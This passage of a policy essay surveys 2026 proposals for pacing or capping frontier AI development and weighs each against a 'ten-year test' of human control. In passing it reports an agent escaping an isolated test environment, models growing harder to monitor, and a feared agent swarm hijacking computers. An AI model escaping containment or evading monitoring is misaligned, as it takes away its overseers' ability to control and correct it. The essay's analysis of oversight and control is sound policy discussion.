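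*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that this threshold may not be far away.

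OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

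Accuracy at predicting the next word is useful for comparing one AI with another, as long as companies use the same text and no model has seen it in training. It is much less useful for comparing AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, which could do very little else. Developers can also make a model far more capable by training it on tasks or giving it tools, without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

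OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text. But Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI says the pause significantly weakened its competitive position. If so, the pause is better evidence of restraint than the proposal, though the company decided for itself when to start again.

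If the ceiling held, it would help people pass the ten-year test, because they could still follow the AI's reasoning well enough to overrule it. Much depends on what counts as growth in human abilities. If that growth included what people can do with AI's help, each better AI would raise the ceiling for the next.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow AI progress. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face worried him. He thought that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

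Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks already do for government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might prevent such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

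The essay fits a distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) between three abilities: developing AI safely, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Evaluators inside a company mainly help with judging the risk, so someone still has to be able to make the company stop.

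*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow the development of the most advanced AI in general. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

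Anthropic has begun to follow a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will also delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, Häggström thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50, and he advises stopping the car.

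The arithmetic mostly supports Häggström, who supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the start of recursive self-improvement to a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower end of Amodei's range. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research during each wait. However, Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

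A speed limit on AI progress could give governments time to train officials and outside experts, but they would have to use the time for that. It also wouldn't cap how capable AI becomes. After ten years of careful progress, people might face an AI just as far beyond them as the one they would otherwise have faced after five.

### An assembly chosen by lot

Most of Amodei's plan requires rivals to slow down together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly to help the rivals do so. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, and these members then hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations.

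Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, would similarly gain more from a shared slowdown than from a brief lead that might ruin everyone. They conclude that these rivals need assurance that the others will slow down too, rather than a world authority to coerce them.

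Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side trusts. Evaluators whom AI companies bring in to judge them by their own thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

Whether the race really is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the racers think it is. In the earlier example of two laboratories, one that rushed while its rival was careful gained 8, and both gained 5 if both were careful, so cheating paid. Now suppose that rushing has a chance *r* of ruining everyone, at a cost of 20. A laboratory with a careful rival then does better by being careful too if

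8 × (1 − *r*) − 20 × *r* < 5,

which means that *r* must be above about 11 per cent. A laboratory that put the risk at 2 per cent would rush even if an assembly proved that its rival was being careful. The assembly might therefore achieve more by persuading leaders that the danger is real than by acting as a witness.

National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended much more liberal abortion laws, and in a 2018 referendum 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI could close a data centre only if governments gave it the power to do so.

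Assemblies would do well on one part of the ten-year test, because each new group would practise making difficult public decisions. Their weakness is information, since members would need advisers who neither worked for AI companies nor got all their facts from AI.

### Not building superintelligence

Countries could also agree not to build superintelligence, at least until they know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes an agreement led by the United States and China that might last for decades. Under it, people could keep using existing AI.

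The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Limits on computing would not be enough without limits on research. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice the number used for DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

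Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped without the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They admit that the agreement would mean losing useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist.

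If this agreement worked, it would do the most to keep people able to overrule AI. It might still fail the ten-year test, because a ministry that relies on existing AI can lose its skilled staff. Inspectors would also need wide powers over chips and research. The council in charge would begin with only the United States and China as members, so other countries could reasonably ask how they could change its decisions.

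### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted much weaker measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In an accord on policing their own AI development, each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that companies were to designate a team to prevent their AI from accidentally breaking into other systems. The accord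 states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the agreement. By the ten-year test, this is a serious defect. If a company's AI took over most of its research, the board might know, but the government could find out only if the company told it. A public authority that received the reports would also need staff who could understand them.

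California requires somewhat more. A 2025 state law makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines for violations. According to Amodei's second essay, the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than any of these, but it has not passed.

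Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. With those figures, the government could see authority passing to AI early enough to respond.

### Whether any alternative would last

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, welcomes OpenAI's proposal and shares its opposition to a handover, but adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He doubts that any way of keeping people in charge would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Except for not building superintelligence, he thinks every alternative to a handover that he knows of would be worse or too unstable to last.

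The instability would come largely from competition, which also drives drift. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes how competitive pressure could persist even if people solved alignment, because companies run by AIs could decide and act much faster than those run by people.

Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against arrangements meant to last after people build a superintelligence, because a term of office or a list of reserved decisions would then depend on the AI's willingness to respect it. The objection is weaker when the AI is less capable, because people could still enforce the same arrangements. Not building superintelligence could be unstable too. Scher and colleagues warn that progress in AI could make their agreement less effective, and a secret project becomes easier to hide as computing gets cheaper.

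Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people can stay in control. As Mowshowitz describes his view, people would use AI to monitor and control other AIs, and aligned AIs would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak also thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. His plan requires a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's waiting periods are early attempts at such a cap. Until one of them is binding, Barak's plan describes a goal more than a way to reach it.

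Jack Despain Zhou argues that no AI could be good enough to settle the matter, because perfect alignment is impossible. In Zhou's view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, with no single set of wishes to carry out. A permanent peace between those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist it. Zhou concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone, and refuses to consent to such authority.

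This gives people a reason to prefer an unstable arrangement to a permanent one, because those who lose under the unstable one can try again. Mowshowitz could reply that an arrangement may collapse into something worse before they get the chance, and Zhou's argument includes no way to prevent that. If enough people refused consent, they could stop a handover, because it needs their agreement. Refusing would do much less to stop drift, unless those people also kept doing some of the work themselves.
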